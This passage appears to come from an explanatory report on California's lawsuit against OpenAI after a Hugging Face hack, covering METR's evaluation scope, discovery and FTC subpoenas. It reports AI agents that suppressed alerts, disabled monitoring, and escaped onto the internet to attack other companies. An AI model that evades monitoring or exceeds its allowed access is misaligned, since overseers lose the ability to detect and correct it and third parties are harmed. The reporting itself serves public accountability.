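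The August report also couldn't have supplied the main evidence for the state's case, because METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards worked. Bonta could use OpenAI's own publications for evidence on safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

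Outside researchers seem to have contributed indirectly to California's lawsuit against OpenAI by adding to its list of incidents, though the state would probably have sued anyway. After the Hugging Face attack, both these researchers and OpenAI found more incidents in which agents had used the internet in unintended ways, and NPR reported that the lawsuit mentions these events. AI companies had disclosed some of their agents' escapes only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters in CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

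OpenAI denies stonewalling the state and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He also thought that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could then give a court material that OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation, unless the two sides settled first.

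The FTC may also seek evidence from an evaluator. NDTV Profit reported that the agency expected to examine METR as part of its inquiry, although METR doesn't sell an AI product. A private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse an organisation from answering a government subpoena, so officials might be able to obtain findings that a developer had kept out of a public report. Developers know this, and some may show evaluators less as a result.
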